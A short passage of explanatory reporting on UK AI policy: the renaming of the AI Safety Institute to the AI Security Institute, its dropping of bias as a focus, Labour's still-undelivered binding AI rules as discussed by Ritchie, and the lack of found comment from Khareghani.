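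Ilott and Leung note in *Our First Year* that the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said in its announcement that the institute would not focus on bias, one of the main risks in Khareghani's essay.

Labour had still not delivered the binding rules it promised when Ritchie wrote, about two years after the election. Ritchie argues that in 2024 the case for such a law relied heavily on what AI might one day be able to do, and that AI systems have since become capable enough to justify it.

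Searches found no comment by Khareghani on any of these policies. She may have said more in talks. CompTIA listed her as a speaker at its London conference in October 2023, and the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Knowledge Foundation in Dubai lists her as a speaker at its Knowledge Summit.
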